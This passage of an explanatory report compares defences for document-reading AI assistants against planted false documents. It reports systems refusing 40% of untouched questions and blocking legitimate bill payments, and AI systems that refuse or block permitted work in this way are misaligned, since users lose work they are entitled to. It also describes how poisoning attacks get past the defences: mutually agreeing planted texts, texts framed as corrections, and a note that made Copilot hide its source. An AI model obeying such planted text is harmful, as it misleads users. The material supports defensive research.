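An extractor reads the documents and turns them into short claims, each with a subject, a relation and an object (such as "coltsfoot, supports, sleep") and a source. An auditor compares the claims from different documents and rejects the risky ones. A gate then decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. This gate is a language model, unlike the one in design B. If the claims are enough, a synthesiser writes the answer from them alone.

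The auditor's risk score for a claim *c* is

$$\mathrm{risk}(c) = I(c)\,\bigl(1 - S(c)\bigr)$$

where *S* is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with *c*, and *I* measures how much the answer changes without *c*. Both run from 0 to 1, and the auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65. A planted claim typically has little support and a lot of influence.

Yu and colleagues planted one Confundo-style text per question in five public collections. An ordinary RAG system endorsed the false claim in 27.5% of cases and RobustRAG in 14.3%. Cordon-MAS did so in 2.1% (5 of 241), but it took 2.2 times as long as the ordinary system and cost 2.8 times as much to run.

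Cordon-MAS also refused to answer 40% of questions when nobody had planted anything. On the collections where the researchers checked correctness, 78% to 86% of its answers were right, compared with 46% to 67% for the ordinary system, which answered every question. The researchers estimate that Cordon-MAS answered about 49% of all questions correctly and the ordinary system about 53%. Cordon-MAS refused many questions that the ordinary system got wrong. Whether that is worth the extra cost depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

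Most of the protection seems to come from comparing sources, although Yu and colleagues attribute it to keeping raw text away from the synthesiser. When they removed the auditor, attacks succeeded 41% of the time, compared with 6% for the full system in that test, even though the synthesiser still saw only extracted claims. A false statement can remain false when it is shortened to a claim. Ben's note would become "all staff, may see, pay bands", which still contains everything he wanted the model to believe.

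Like RobustRAG's voting, this works less well on a firm's files. Suppose only the staff handbook covers parental leave. No other document supports its claim, so *S* is 0. If *I* is 0.9, the risk is also 0.9, and the auditor rejects a correct answer. Three leftover copies of a withdrawn pay policy, however, would support one another. If one current policy contradicts them, each old claim has *S* = 2/3, and its risk is only 0.3 even when *I* is 0.9.

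Attackers can exploit this by planting several texts that agree. In one test, 70% of such claims got past the auditor. Yu and colleagues also tried planting five texts that present the false claim as a correction of an earlier view. This is similar to the wiki note, which relies on the word "now". On a collection of scientific claims, the attack succeeded 62% of the time against the ordinary system and 26% of the time against Cordon-MAS, even with an added check of whether each claim was plausible. Like TrustRAG, that check relies on the model's own knowledge, so it wouldn't help with the wiki note.

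The main figure of 2.1% may also be too low. On the same scientific claims, the success rate was 2.0% in one sample of questions and 26.5% in another.

### Wrong answers, and instructions that belong in documents

Eve's false sales report would still mislead Bob if his assistant ran on CaMeL or FIDES, because the assistant only read documents and answered his question, and took no action that a policy could block. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They left one AgentDojo attack, which makes the assistant recommend a particular destination to a traveller, out of their count of successful attacks because it changes only the text of the reply. Restricting the assistant to trusted text when it answers could prevent the attack, but they expect that to make the assistant much less useful.

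A false answer can also lead to an action later, for instance if Ben forwards it to Amira and she acts on it. By then the claim is outside the system that tracked its label.

Documents that are supposed to direct the assistant create the opposite problem. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions, such as paying a bill. Under FIDES, reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the system blocks the payment. Costa and colleagues regard most of these failures as correct behaviour, but the bill remains unpaid. The right action depended on what the agent read in 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks, compared with 5% of the office tasks and 10% of the travel tasks. Offices have plenty of similar work, such as following onboarding checklists, expense rules and HR memos.

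One way to relax the block is to scan a document for planted instructions and upgrade its label to "trusted" if the scan finds none. Costa and colleagues mention this option but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. The scan would work poorly on the wiki note, which contains no instruction to find. Content filters and Fan and colleagues' applicability audit have a similar problem with such a note.

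### Sources, approval and restricted authorship

If the assistant has to answer from untrusted text, it can at least show the user where the text came from. FIDES keeps the integrity label on text in the final reply, so the interface can display it. This is stronger than asking a model to cite its sources, because Eve's report got Copilot to leave out its source but couldn't remove a label that ordinary code attaches. If each label were a set of writers, Bob might see that his figures came from a file only Eve had edited. But people may stop noticing a warning that appears on most answers, as it would in a firm where everyone edits the wiki.

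A system can also ask the user to approve an action. SEAgent can pause, show the path the information took, and let the user refuse (the default), allow the action once, or always allow that path. Costa and colleagues warn that people tire of frequent requests and that attackers can manipulate the person as well as the model. Approval also works only if the user can see the harm, and in Bhatt and colleagues' example, Alice saw nothing wrong with the meeting date. "Always allow" adds another risk because the exception covers a path rather than a particular text, so a page planted later could use it too.

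For questions about access, the most promising reply is a small collection of policies with few authors. Suppose only Amira and Clara can edit a folder of access policies. The firm could let a document *d* settle who receives pay data only if

$$W(d) \subseteq \{\text{Amira}, \text{Clara}\}$$

Ben's note fails this test, however convincing it is, because any of the 40 staff could have written it. The policies in the folder pass, so the assistant can answer from them and act on them. Amira could then ask it to carry out the pay memo, provided the memo is in the folder. Yu and colleagues similarly conclude from their failures that when planted documents agree with one another, the system needs evidence from outside the text, such as provenance, the standing of the source or a cryptographic signature.

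Someone has to maintain the folder, because the labels can't show that the firm has withdrawn a policy or that Clara copied a paragraph from the wiki. The folder can also cover only a few subjects. HR can't take over the sales team's customer notes, so an answer about a customer will still depend on pages that any salesperson can edit.
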